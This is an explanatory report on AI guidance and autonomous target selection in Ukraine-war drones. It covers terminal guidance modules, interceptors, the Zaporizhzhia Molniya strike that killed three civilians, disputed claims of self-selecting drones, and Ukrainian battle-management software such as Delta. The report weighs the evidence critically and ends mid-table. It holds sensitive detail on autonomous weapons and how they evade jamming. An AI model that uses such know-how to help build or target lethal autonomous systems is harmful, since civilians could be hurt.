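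### What a tenfold rise could mean

Other Ukrainian government figures count companies and products, so they don't show how many drones use AI. More than 200 companies make AI drones, and 46 AI products are on sale at Brave1 Market, the state's online shop for military units, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026). The armed forces use more than 70 AI systems to attack targets.

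Hit counts are more useful. LB.ua reports about 105,800 verified drone hits for January 2026 and 200,218 for June. If guided hits rose tenfold while all hits roughly doubled, the guided share rose about fivefold. The table applies that increase to three assumed starting shares. It uses June to represent the summer because the ministry named no month.

| Assumed guided share of hits in January | Guided hits in January | Guided hits after a tenfold rise | Share of June's hits |
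|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | about 1,100 | about 10,600 | 5 percent |
| 5 percent | about 5,300 | about 53,000 | 26 percent |
| 10 percent | about 10,600 | about 106,000 | 53 percent |

The share can't have started much above a fifth, because guided hits would then have exceeded the total number of hits. Any lower starting share is consistent with the announcement, so guided drones may have accounted for one hit in twenty by the summer of 2026, or for more than half.

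The ministry can probably tell which hits were guided. Units earn points for every hit they can prove on video, which they exchange for new equipment. Fedorov, by then defence minister, said about 95 percent of drone units take part, according to *181+ тис. дронів, НРК, РЕБ та іншої техніки вже поставлено на фронт* (2026). The ministry says the system shows which technologies give the best results. It could therefore publish the number of guided hits, which would be easier to judge than the ratio.

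Later totals don't separate guided drones either. Ukrinform's *Сили оборони цьогоріч уразили дронами понад 2 мільйони ворожих цілей* (2026) reports more than 257,000 hits in October and over 2 million for the year by 19 November. Interfax-Ukraine reported that by October, contracts for FPV drones in 2026 were 54 percent above the total for all of 2025. So the number of guided drones could have risen considerably even if their share stayed the same.

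Figures for Russia are scarcer still. Russian developers announced in May 2025 that they had begun serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target an operator has picked. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* identifies 705 AI-relevant components, such as processors and sensors, in Russian unmanned systems, more than half of them from US-based companies. The component data helps explain how Russia builds these systems under sanctions, but doesn't show how many it flies.

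### Why the modules spread quickly

The guidance is a separate product from the drone, so a factory can keep its airframe and add a module. A typical module is a chip with software, sometimes with its own camera, and is smaller than a bar of soap. The Fourth Law's module fits between the rails that usually hold an FPV drone's front camera, and CSIS found that dozens of drone makers had adopted it. Each new type of drone needs manual adjustment, and for the rival ZIR kit the whole process can take from several weeks to a month.

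Developers also kept the software small. A model that only has to recognise a few kinds of vehicle can run on a cheap processor, and engineers can retrain it quickly when Russian crews change their camouflage. The ministry lets vetted companies train models on selected combat footage inside a protected system, so the footage never leaves its control. More than 100 companies have access to a newer collection called Brave1 Dataroom, according to ForUa. Each verified hit also adds a training video, so developers get more data as drone use grows.

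Approval became faster as well. Ukraine cleared 140 types of drone for military use in the first nine months of 2024, about 16 a month, and 413 between January and mid-July 2026, about 63 a month. These figures cover all drones, guided or not. The army also began to approve guidance modules separately, which lets it buy them without committing to a particular aircraft.

In September 2026 the ministry tested seven companies' products under the same rules. *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, an article on the news site Censor.NET, describes them. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 m and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Two hits in three attempts were enough to pass. Six companies passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

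This was a clear advance on May 2025, when the manufacturer said FPV cameras couldn't recognise anything from 500 m, although the drones in the test were larger than many FPV drones. The test was still easy to pass by luck. A product that hits half the time has a 50 percent chance of scoring at least two out of three, and one that hits three times in four has an 84 percent chance. The published rules also don't mention jamming.

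The short training, a day at most, helped as well, and drone schools now include guided flight in their ordinary courses, according to CSIS.

In March 2026 Fedorov ordered officials to choose drones by a ranking built from combat data, with 80 percent of the budget for proven products and 20 percent for new ones, according to UNN's *Fedorov wants to eliminate the "zoo of solutions" in drone procurement*. If guided drones hit more often, they will rise in the ranking and the army will buy more of them. Fedorov said a drone has to fly, hit targets and prove itself at the front, but he mentioned no criterion for how long a person stays in control.

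### Fibre-optic drones, which leave the pilot in control

Fibre-optic drones offer another way around jamming. The drone unreels a thin glass cable that carries the picture and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio link to jam and the pilot can steer and make decisions until the moment of impact. Soldiers have used wire-guided missiles on the same principle for decades. Russia began to use fibre-optic drones effectively in mid-2024, while its machine vision was still unreliable, and a year later the Institute for the Study of War found Ukraine racing to catch up.

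The army has published better figures for fiber-optic drones than for AI guidance. *Defense Ministry updates procurement mechanism for fiber-optic drones* (2026) reports that Ukraine's state purchaser delivered 374,000 of them in 2025 and had already delivered more than 92 percent of that number in 2026 by April. That is about 344,000 drones in three or four months, roughly three times the monthly rate in 2025. The 2025 total is 37 times the 10,000 AI-guided drones that Ukraine ordered in 2024.

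Fibre has its own drawbacks. The drone has to carry the spool, which leaves less capacity for explosives and batteries, and it can't fly farther than the cable reaches. The cable can snag or break. Cable prices have swung by a factor of two to six, sometimes within weeks, so manufacturers with fixed-price contracts risked being unable to deliver. In late March 2026 the ministry began to adjust contract prices to the cost of cable and spools.

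A drone guided by fibre-optic cable can still be shot down. In May 2026 Ukraine confirmed that it was using in combat AI gun turrets that detect and track drones by themselves and can shoot down fibre-optic ones, according to OECD's *Ukraine Deploys AI Turrets for Autonomous Drone Interception in Combat* (2026), a partly machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents.

Engineers have also tried to protect the radio link. Vector, a scout drone made by the German company Quantum Systems, searches for free frequencies and switches when an enemy jams the one in use. At a Brave1 demonstration in 2026, manufacturers showed the first modular FPV drones with variable frequencies, according to RBC-Ukraine.

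In 2025 the two armies could get around jamming without letting drones steer themselves, by buying fibre-optic drones that a person controlled throughout, and they bought large numbers of them. But these drones still need a skilled pilot for the final approach, and a cable is hardly practical for attacking a convoy 200 km away. The shortage of trained pilots and the wish to strike farther behind the front explain the spread of self-steering drones at least as well as jamming does.

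### Interceptors and the problem of speed

Interceptor drones attack other drones, mainly the Shahed-type aircraft that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, and are far cheaper than air-defence missiles. According to Interfax-Ukraine, Fedorov said that interceptors shot down more than 33,000 Russian drones in March 2026, and that the army had already received twice as many of them under state contracts that year as in all of 2025. He didn't say how many of the interceptors could steer themselves.

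For interceptor drones, the main difficulty is speed. The F7 LITAVR, made by the Ukrainian company F-Drones, flies at up to 300 km/h. If its video link had the two- to three-second delay that CSIS reports for FPV drones, at top speed it would be 170 to 250 m beyond the position shown on the pilot's screen. At that speed, it would close a 2 km gap to a drone flying at 200 km/h in 72 seconds from behind, or about 14 seconds head-on.

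According to *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works on LITAVR* (2026), the system highlights a target from up to 2 km away, the operator checks it by eye and presses a button marked "Intercept", and the drone flies to the target by itself. While the link holds, the operator can still change the thrust or detonate the charge from the ground, so the last human decision can come after the lock. Every LITAVR built since March 2026 has the system, and the manufacturer kept the price at 83,000 hryvnias, about $1,900. RBC-Ukraine lists jamming, bad weather and human error among the problems that guidance helps interceptors overcome.

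Another Ukrainian system goes further, automating 95 percent of an interception from launch to the destruction of the target, and has passed a combat trial in the Kharkiv region, according to the ministry's account in UNN's *Next-generation interceptors*. The headline of Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* describes the person's remaining role as a single click. The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what the ministry counted. If the click approves the attack, a person still makes the most important choice, but has only seconds to check an object that software may have found and labelled.

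When an interceptor hits the wrong target, that target is usually an unmanned machine, which may be why Ukrainian officials promote this kind of automation so openly. Falling wreckage still endangers crews on the ground, but the hardest legal question, whether the person targeted is a civilian, seldom arises.

### What Kyiv says about the human decision

Ukrainian officials have said since at least 2024 that a human must make any decision to strike with drones that attack people and vehicles. Alex Bornyakov, a deputy minister, acknowledged the ethical tension when he presented a prototype recognition drone that June, according to DroneXL (2026). In early 2025 CSIS found that people still made the decisions to attack, though it thought they might later move to a more supervisory role. Around the turn of 2026, Reuters repeated Kyiv's position, and the ministry restated it in September.

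DroneXL also reports that supporters of AI targeting say artillery fired at a map coordinate hits whatever is there, whereas a drone can confirm that it sees a military vehicle. This is a fair point against artillery but a weaker one against an ordinary FPV drone, whose pilot can also look at the vehicle before striking it.

The promise has not visibly changed in 2026, but its wording varies on what the person decides. In September the ministry said that a person makes the decision on "use". RBC-Ukraine reported that soldiers will decide when to switch on the hands-off guidance in a given mission. According to ForUa, the ministry said that a person makes the final decision on both the target and the strike.

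Software has taken over more of the work before that decision. An interviewee in a Radio Svoboda report says a pilot may not even see a target that the AI has already spotted from a kilometre away and framed with a square. Mex said he could set a rough waypoint several kilometres away and leave the system to home in once its camera picked up the target. If a crew sends a medium-range drone to search an area of the map and nobody confirms the vehicle it finds, the crew has kept the promise about "use" even though no person chose the target.

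## Wreckage and disputed claims: drones that choose their own target

In what specialists call autonomous target selection, a drone searches an area and its software chooses what to attack, without anyone confirming the target. With lock-on, a pilot chooses the target. Ukrainian officials say both armies have now tried autonomous target selection in combat. Their evidence about Russia comes from wreckage, while the claims about Ukraine's own drones come mostly from the people who built or ordered them.

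### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone, shaped roughly like a model aeroplane, flew into Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine about 14 km from the front. It was heading for a petrol station but hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering below. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

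Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported for The New York Times that no pilot was flying the drone. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage told him that operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, and that software on board picked the exact target once it got close. They thought the target was most likely the propane tanks, which the software could recognise. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Times that the strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

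Some retellings claim more than the investigators did. The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), another machine-written incident entry, says the drone independently selected and struck the petrol station. According to Kramer, people selected the station and the drone never reached it.

The drone was a Molniya, a fixed-wing attack drone made of plywood and foam. It costs about $300 and flies at up to 80 km/h, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Nga triển khai UAV nhựa xốp dùng AI*, a Vietnamese newspaper article based on agency reports. At that speed it needs more than ten minutes to cover 14 km, so if it had no link to an operator, the last human decision came at least ten minutes before the explosion.

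In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry who goes by "Flash", said the new Molniya drones have no antennas or satellite navigation. They navigate by camera to a set point, then look for a target. He said they usually run YOLOv5, a widely available program that recognises objects in pictures and marks each one with a box, a label and a score. Other software then has to pick one box, perhaps the one with the highest score, and steer towards it. The drone's choice of target depends on that selection rule and on which labels its developers told it to accept.

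### Which evidence came from which drone

The argument that software picked the target rests mainly on five findings, but a drone following a fixed route by camera would also explain most of them.

| Finding | Where it came from | Would a fixed route explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna for an operator's signal | Debris from this attack and others in the city | Yes |
| No radio signals | Air-defence officials' account of the group of about six drones that included the fatal one | Yes |
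| Nvidia Jetson Orin computer | Reporters photographed it in two unexploded drones; officials say it was also in the drone that struck | Yes, if the drone navigated by camera |
| Stored images of the terrain | Officials' reading of an unencrypted computer from the attack | Yes |
| Code listing kinds of target, such as propane tanks | Officials' reading of the same computer | Hardly |

The Times reporters saw debris from two Russian drones that had failed to explode and photographed the computer in each. Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed a Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. This is the best-verified item on the list, but neither computer came from the drone that killed Bubynets. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by the independent Russian news site, points out that the wreckage of that drone doesn't appear in the Times article.

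Officials say investigators recovered unencrypted computers from the fatal attack as well as from intact test drones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. But about six drones flew in the group, so the computers may not have come from the one that hit the wall. Irtafax's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026) reported that Ukrainian forces brought down 58 drones of several types over the city that day. With that much debris, matching a computer to one explosion depends on a record of where investigators found each piece, and the officials have not published one.

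### Could the drone have followed a fixed route?

A missing antenna doesn't prove that a drone chose its own target, because it could have followed a preset route, much as an airliner's autopilot does. The Times considered this explanation but argued that such a drone wouldn't need an Nvidia chip. The passage appears in Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă”*, a Romanian translation of the Times report.

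That argument is unconvincing because satellite navigation is unreliable near Zaporizhzhia. Where the enemy jams it, a drone on a fixed route can navigate by camera instead, as Ukraine's medium-range drones do. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* quotes a developer whose drones recognise features such as crossroads and use them to correct their position. This software needs a camera and a fairly capable computer. The Jetson starts at $249, which nearly doubles the price of a $300 drone, so the builders clearly had a reason to include it, but the need to navigate without satellites could have been enough.

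The list of target types is stronger evidence that the drone could choose its own target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need software that recognises propane tanks. The drone would have been a poor way for the Russians to test recognition software that wasn't connected to the steering, since it explodes and can't send its pictures home. Russian scout drones could have filmed the impacts, as the Times notes, but the film wouldn't show what the software had recognised.

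A pilot could also have controlled the drone through a fibre-optic cable, which would explain the missing antenna and the radio silence. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that Russia was already testing a fibre-optic Molniya. However, that version would carry a spool of cable, which none of the investigators mentions, and its pilot would not need stored terrain images.

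The drone probably carried software for choosing an aiming point. It is unknown whether the software had chosen one by the time the drone hit the wall. The investigators inferred that the propane tanks were the target from what the drone could recognise and where it was going, but a drone flying a fixed route with the same navigation fault would have hit the same building. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described it to Kramer as a "preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects", which suggests less autonomy than a drone that chooses its own target.

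An outside laboratory could test much of this. It would need a copy of the computer's memory, proof of which drone it came from, and the program that turned recognised objects into steering commands. It could then run the software on film of the approach to the petrol station and see which target the software picked. A flight log, if the computer kept one, would be even better evidence.

### One side's forensics, and a person's choice of a civilian site

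Ukrainian investigators did all the publicly described forensic work on the fatal drone. Ukraine has an interest in the result, because a finding that Russia lets machines kill civilians strengthens the Ukrainian case for tighter controls on chips. That doesn't make the finding false, and letting foreign reporters photograph the debris was a reasonable step towards openness. Nvidia's confirmation is independent, but it establishes only what hardware was in two other drones, not what software they ran.

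Russia has not offered a competing account. The Russian defence ministry had not commented when the first reports of AI-equipped Molniyas appeared in early July, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh. *Российская «Молния» атаковала цель без пилота*, an article on the Russian news portal Rambler, repeated the claim, citing only Beskrestnov.

Beskrestnov said that a Molniya shot down that July carried an extra circuit to blow it up if someone opened the top cover, yet the officials say that the computers weren't encrypted. A builder trying to keep a secret would normally encrypt them as well. Perhaps the Russians trusted the explosive to protect the data, or perhaps they hadn't finished the system. Neither possibility is evidence against the officials' account, but someone checking it would want to know why the computers weren't encrypted.

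Even if the investigators are right about everything, a person had already chosen the petrol station as the destination. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia was testing its self-steering drones on pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, and on military recruitment centres, but they didn't know why. None of the accounts suggests that this station was supplying the army. If it wasn't, the attack was already unlawful when somebody entered that destination, whichever part of the station the software then picked.

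Kramer also reports the argument that such drones are safer than artillery. That argument assumes that developers want their software to avoid civilian objects, but according to the officials, the developers in the Zaporizhzhia case had trained theirs to find such objects.

We can also learn little from the deaths about how well the software distinguishes people from objects, because nobody claims it aimed at the three victims. They died because the drone didn't get past a building. A pilot with a working video feed might have steered around the building, or might have hit the propane tanks and killed more people.

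Tom's Hardware reports that the city's defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' software, and put up roughly 240 miles of anti-drone netting. The sheeting is a cheap precaution which shows that local commanders believe the drones can recognise objects, but it isn't independent evidence that they can.

### The V2U, and how much a parts list can prove

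Russia had used similar equipment before, on a fixed-wing drone called the V2U. Ukrainian military intelligence took one apart and published the results in June 2025. It found a Jetson Orin on a Chinese circuit board, and said the drone had been in combat since that February. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* lists other parts, including an Intel wireless adapter, a Sony light sensor and a Swiss microcontroller. Most of the rest, from motors to batteries, was Chinese. The agency concluded that the V2U navigates by stored photographs of the terrain, probably because of Ukrainian jamming.

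The parts fit that conclusion well, but Ukrainians have disagreed about what else the computer does. Military intelligence described a drone that selects targets by itself. A Ukrainian military commentator quoted in United24 Media's *Ukraine reportedly shoots down Russia's new AI-powered Shahed-136 drone* said that the V2U used it for terminal targeting, "essentially functioning as a self-guiding warhead". A seeker like that might only follow a target a person has chosen. The same computer can do both jobs, so the parts alone don't show whether the drone selects its own targets.

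Amy McAuliffe, a weapons-technology specialist, writes that Russia fielded the V2U as a fully autonomous drone in early 2025. But Ukrainian air-defence experts interviewed by the Times said that self-targeting tests began only a few months before May 2026, and that some V2U tests covered only the last stretch of the flight. If they are right, the drone flew for about a year before anyone tried letting it choose its own targets.

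McAuliffe adds that V2Us from late 2025 had no external communications equipment, which she takes as a sign that no operator controlled them. No pilot could have steered these drones by radio, but they could have flown to points that someone entered before launch, so the missing equipment doesn't show that they chose their own targets. The earlier V2U with the Intel adapter may have had a wireless link, or its builders may have used the adapter only to load data on the ground.

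Most of what has been published about Russian target selection since then comes from one man, Beskrestnov. In June 2026 he said that both sides were still in the early stages of combat testing software that chooses a target, according to tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju*. He then posted that a Molniya carrying only a camera and a computer had hit a Ukrainian facility, and that Russia had been using the V2U to train its neural network, as relayed in Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. On 3 July he wrote that Russia was using autonomous Molniyas "en masse" in Zaporizhzhia, according to Levytska (2026), *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*. In a September interview summarised in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), he said that V2Us had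 attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May.

Beskrestnov knows the subject and sees a lot of wreckage, but half a dozen articles that quote him are only one source. His "early stages" in June is also hard to reconcile with his "en masse" in early July, unless the Russians moved extremely fast or he was using the words loosely. The Times still called the system experimental in August.

Conflict Armament Research, a private firm that traces weapons, examined downed Russian drones and found that Russian forces were adopting AI-enhanced weapons, according to a copy of an earlier Times investigation in the AI Incident Database. But "AI-enhanced" also covers ordinary lock-on, so the finding is stronger evidence of the general trend than of the claim about the V2U. To confirm that claim, a firm like this would have to run a V2U's software and see whether it selects an object that nobody has marked.

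### What Ukrainians say about their own drones

The earliest Ukrainian claim concerns the Saker Scout, a quadcopter made by the company Saker. In October 2023, New Scientist reported Saker's claim that the drone could find and attack 64 kinds of Russian military object without an operator, and that it had already done so on a small scale. Saker had a commercial interest in making this claim. A recording of an attack, together with the drone's log, would support it if the log showed that the software labelled a vehicle and started the dive without a command from the ground.

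CSIS found in early 2025 that people still made the decisions to attack. This doesn't refute Saker's claim, because CSIS was describing normal practice across the army and could easily have missed a few trials by one company.

In June 2026, the head of Aero Center, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, made a more specific claim to New Scientist about a single battlefield test some two years earlier. As Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises the claim, ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and they killed two Russian soldiers. The article qualifies the account with "if true". Tom's Hardware later repeated the account as fact, without adding evidence.

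McAuliffe doubts that the drones selected anyone. She notes reports that they were pre-programmed, which could mean that their builders gave them a route and perhaps points to attack. It could also mean only that someone set the area they would search, in which case the drones still selected their own targets. The term alone doesn't settle which happened, and nobody has published the program.

A manufacturer gains publicity by claiming to be first. But an order to attack everything is awkward to admit, because the drones could not spare a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender, so pure invention is a little less likely. Confirming the claim would require the unit's report and video from a drone as it attacked, ideally matched with a Russian record of two deaths at that place and time. Video of the explosions from a second drone would prove that the men died, but not that software had picked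 them.

The statement about Crimea comes from a more senior source. In late July 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told the Times that Ukraine had tested an entirely autonomous system in the occupied peninsula in recent months. He said the drones attacked fuel depots and military equipment and killed no civilians. According to McAuliffe, Fedorov described a drone that selects targets without communicating with a pilot and said Ukraine doesn't mass-produce it.

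Fedorov was in a position to know about the tests, but he had also spent years promoting the technology. In the earlier Times investigation, he said Ukraine was trying to "stimulate development of every stage of autonomy". No one has publicly disputed that the Crimea tests took place, but no one outside the Ukrainian government has confirmed how the targets were chosen. Satellite pictures of a burnt depot couldn't show whether an operator had entered its position before launch. A drone flying a fixed route could hit a fuel depot, which is large, doesn't move and appears on maps. A strike on a truck that had arrived after launch would be much better evidence that the drone had chosen its own target. Fedorov's assurance about civilians is also difficult to check from outside, because Russia controls the area.

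The Bumblebee is grouped with these drones mainly because of how people write about it. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) describes the new Ukrainian drones as able to "fly, hunt, and attack Russians with little human control". At Borysivka, however, the crew chose the building before the software took over, so the software provided only terminal guidance. Showing that a Bumblebee can also hunt would require a documented attack on a target its crew had not chosen.

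### A point, an object or a whole class

The phrase "chose its own target" covers very different amounts of delegation, depending on what a person had already decided before the software took over.

| What the software picks | What a person has already picked | Reported examples |
|---|---|---|
| A point on a chosen object | One vehicle or building | The Bumblebee at Borysivka, and most terminal guidance |
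| An object in a chosen place | A petrol station or depot | Zaporizhzhia, and possibly the fuel depots in Crimea |
| A class of object across an area | The area and the list of classes | The Saker Scout as its maker described it |

McAuliffe calls the Zaporizhzhia strike "partial autonomy" because people picked the general target and software picked the final strike point. If the petrol station is the object, the propane tanks are only a point on it, so the strike looks close to terminal guidance, and the drone may even count as semi-autonomous under the American definition. Kramer's phrase "chose its exact target" implies that the station is a place and the tanks are an object within it.

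Which of these readings is correct depends on what the drone would have done if the tanks had not been there. If the software would have hit the station anyway, the station was the target. If it would have kept searching and attacked a tank behind a nearby house, people had chosen only a neighbourhood. Nobody has reported how far from the programmed point the software could search, though examining its code might show this.

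A larger search area also makes mistakes more likely, even if the software is just as accurate. Suppose a program correctly labels 90 percent of military trucks and mistakes 2 percent of civilian vehicles for them. In a depot with 10 military trucks and 5 civilian vehicles, it will mark on average 9 military trucks and 0.1 civilian vehicles. A drone that attacks one marked vehicle at random then has about a 1 percent chance of hitting a civilian one. If the same drone searches a district with 10 military trucks and 500 civilian vehicles, the program will mark on average 9 military trucks and 10 civilian vehicles, and the chance of attacking a civilian one rises to about 53 percent.

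The rates are invented and a real drone would not pick at random, but the pattern holds for any recognition software that makes some errors. The risk to civilians depends on how many civilian objects there are for every military one in the area someone has chosen. A quiet stretch of front line from which the civilians have fled may be safer to search than a single street in Zaporizhzhia. A commander therefore learns little from a test result such as "90 percent accurate" until he knows what else will be in front of the camera.

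The Bakhmut test, if it happened as described, went beyond anything in the table. An order to attack everything does not limit drones to certain classes of target, so the only safeguard was the commander's belief that the area held no one except enemy soldiers who were still fighting. If that belief was wrong, the ten drones would have had no way to detect the error.

According to McAuliffe, Ukrainian defence ministry guidelines require a person to verify the target before the final attack. Russia requires no check of each strike and counts it as human control if someone can set a weapon's parameters or switch it off. States at the UN talks on autonomous weapons are still arguing over such differences. Entering a petrol station's position and a list of objects before launch may be enough control under the Russian standard, but not under the Ukrainian one. What Fedorov said Ukraine had tested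 in Crimea would also fall short of the Ukrainian standard, unless someone verified each target before the drones took off.

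## Developer and ministry accounts: battle-management software in Ukraine

Before a strike drone takes off in Ukraine, someone has usually spotted the target through another drone and marked it on a shared digital map. The main program for this is Delta, which Ukraine's Ministry of Defence runs. Delta is battle-management software, meaning that it merges reports from many sources and helps match targets to weapons. Ukrainian accounts agree that people still order the strikes, but AI in Delta increasingly picks out what those people look at.

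### From a video frame to an order

Suppose a Russian supply truck stops under some trees 5 km behind the front as a Ukrainian scout drone passes overhead. The steps in this example follow an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy. James Andreasen, the American helicopter instructor who wrote it, saw the system during a six-month assignment with the US command that supports Ukraine, and he wants the US Army to buy it.

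The drone's crew streams its video into Vezha ("tower"), the part of Delta that shows live feeds. An operator elsewhere has thirty feeds on her screen, which she chose by unit and area from a much larger pool. She isn't looking at this one when Avengers, an AI program that scans video in the background, detects a probable vehicle and an alert flashes beside the feed.

The operator looks at the object and decides what it is. She can call it a truck or only a vehicle, and mark it as enemy or unknown, depending on how much she can see. Once she publishes the report, a marker appears on Delta's map with the coordinates, time, picture and name of the account that reported it. Nearby crews see the marker at once, and analysts can correct it.

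A drone team then checks whether the truck is in range and whether the team has a suitable charge. An artillery unit might instead use GIS Arta, a separate program that highlights the guns within range. The commander for that stretch of front can order the attack or ask the scout crew for a closer look. In Andreasen's example, though, the commander delegated the authority to act before the truck appeared, so the attack doesn't need a new order.

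An FPV pilot can check a truck again through the drone's camera as it approaches, but with artillery the last check before firing is whatever the scout drone still shows.

Méheut and Konovalova (2026) watched a similar sequence from a bunker on the eastern front for their New York Times report, *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*. Coloured frames appeared on the drone video, green for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces and orange where the two were hard to tell apart. A red frame marked a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates, which put a marker on the map, and within minutes three attack drones were in the air. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and the video to two other units. The reporters mention no colour for civilians and don't explain how anyone knew the man was Russian, though his position may have made that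 clear.

### Shared maps, and the AI added to them

Volunteers began developing most of this software before 2022, after the fighting in Donbas had shown how slow Ukraine's artillery was. According to Cooper's *….and now something entirely different…*, Russian forces in 2014 and 2015 combined drones, jamming and guns well enough to shell a position within fifteen minutes of finding it. The volunteer group Army SOS wrote Kropyva ("nettle") in 2014 to calculate artillery fire and help soldiers plan and navigate on a map. GIS Arta grew out of a ballistic calculator that Yaroslav Sherstyuk, an artillery officer and self-taught programmer, wrote in 2013, according to New America's *How Ukraine’s “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against Russia* (2023).

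Delta came from Aerorozvidka, a group of volunteers who flew reconnaissance drones. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* dates its start to 2016, and other accounts put it a year or two earlier. The army resisted it for years. In January 2021 commanders disbanded the unit developing it, and Delta had only about 50 registered users when Russia invaded, compared with more than 200,000 now, according to TechRadar's *Better than Palantir*. When headquarters in Kyiv deployed it in the south in the summer of 2022, it had barely been used in battle, The Japan Times (2022) reported. The ministry took it over in 2023, and in August 2025 the defence minister ordered its use at every level of the armed forces.

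*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists Delta, GIS Arta and Kropyva as AI decision-support systems. The AI label is generous for Kropyva and GIS Arta, because their tasks don't require software that learns from examples. Published descriptions of Kropyva cover a map and a calculator. GIS Arta uses an algorithm to assign guns based on the target's type, position and range, much as a ride-hailing app assigns drivers.

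Most of Delta is ordinary networking, including a map, a messaging service, video streaming and a spreadsheet-like table for planning drone flights. Avengers, the most important AI for targeting, finds objects and suggests what they are. Newer additions include a help assistant that explains Delta's features and SPECTR, a chatbot that answers questions using Delta's data. The Times reported in August 2026 that commanders would soon be able to test SPECTR when planning attacks. In early 2025, CSIS expected that such tools would soon rank targets and suggest which weapon to use.

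An algorithm doesn't have to be AI to affect a decision. An officer who always fires whichever gun GIS Arta highlights has delegated the choice of gun to a fairly simple calculation. But that choice matters less than deciding whether a truck is military, and in the published accounts a person still makes the second decision.

### Griselda, Zvook and the 99 percent

Delta also receives reports that start as text or sound. Griselda, which turns messages and intercepts into map entries, began in March 2022 as a Telegram bot that let civilians report Russian troops. In *Turns chaotic data into goals for the Armed Forces* (Lebedeva, 2024), co-founder Dmytro Shamrai says the system compares each report with satellite data, aerial reconnaissance, hacked databases and earlier sightings, and an operator then decides whether the report is believable. Two operators work each shift, and the decision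 often takes a few seconds. A new operator can learn the job in a few hours.

Shamrai said the army received about 4,000 targets a week this way in 2023. That is about one every two and a half minutes, which would give two operators about five minutes for each if the targets came in evenly around the clock. The operators also have to read the reports they reject, and nobody has said how many there are. The check matters because, Shamrai recalled, Russians spent the first months of the invasion trying to trick Ukrainian forces into attacking civilian sites. Drone crews can later fly to the reported location and look, but this helps only if they do so before somebody fires.

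The CSIS study says AI replaces 99 percent of human labour in "sound and text analysis for intelligence extraction". The figure is an estimate that Griselda's other founder, Oleksiy Teplukhin, gave in an interview. It covers transcribing intercepted Russian conversations, searching them for names, places and other details, and linking those details across many conversations. CSIS compares this to a large call centre full of analysts, but does not report staff numbers or hours before and after AI was introduced. The "sound" is recorded speech, so the figure does not cover Zvook, the acoustic system in the same study.

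The estimate is plausible for transcription, but it implies very little checking. If a person needs four hours to transcribe and annotate one hour of noisy audio, a 99 percent saving leaves 2.4 minutes of human work. Nobody could listen to much of the original in that time, so a misheard village name could easily reach the map. The comparison is partly hypothetical, because without the software the army would probably have left many of the recordings unprocessed.

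Zvook detects aircraft by sound. Each station has a microphone, a curved dish and a small computer, costs about $500 and can hear a drone up to 4.8 km away. In early 2025 the stations covered about 20,000 square kilometres, roughly 3 percent of Ukraine. The AI distinguishes aircraft engines from traffic, birds and voices, and a detection usually reaches Delta within 12 seconds. CSIS gives a false-positive rate of 1.6 percent but doesn't say who measured it, or whether it is a share of the alarms or of all harmless sounds. A share of all harmless sounds would mean far more false alarms, because sounds such as passing cars are much more common than cruise missiles.

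Air-defence crews keep many radars switched off until Zvook raises an alarm, because a transmitting radar attracts Russian attacks. As a result, a drone that Zvook's microphones miss may also pass a radar that is switched off. When Russia introduces a new type of drone, the developers need about a week to collect enough recordings of it.

### How fast, and from when to when

The most quoted claims about this software concern speed. The Asia Business Daily's *Ukraine Destroys Russian Troops with 'Uber App' Program* cites a 2022 Times of London report that GIS Arta had cut the time to an attack from 20 minutes to one or two. In Euromaidan Press' *NATO calls new software developed by Ukrainian Army an “Artillery Uber”*, a NATO official compared Ukrainian crews with German and Dutch ones. A battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps gave Méheut and Konovalova the most recent figure.

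| Claimed time | Starts when | Ends when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 minutes, down from 20 | The enemy's position arrives | The attack begins | The Times of London, 2022, on GIS Arta |
| 30–45 seconds at best | A unit acquires the target | A gun has its fire mission | New America, 2023, on GIS Arta |
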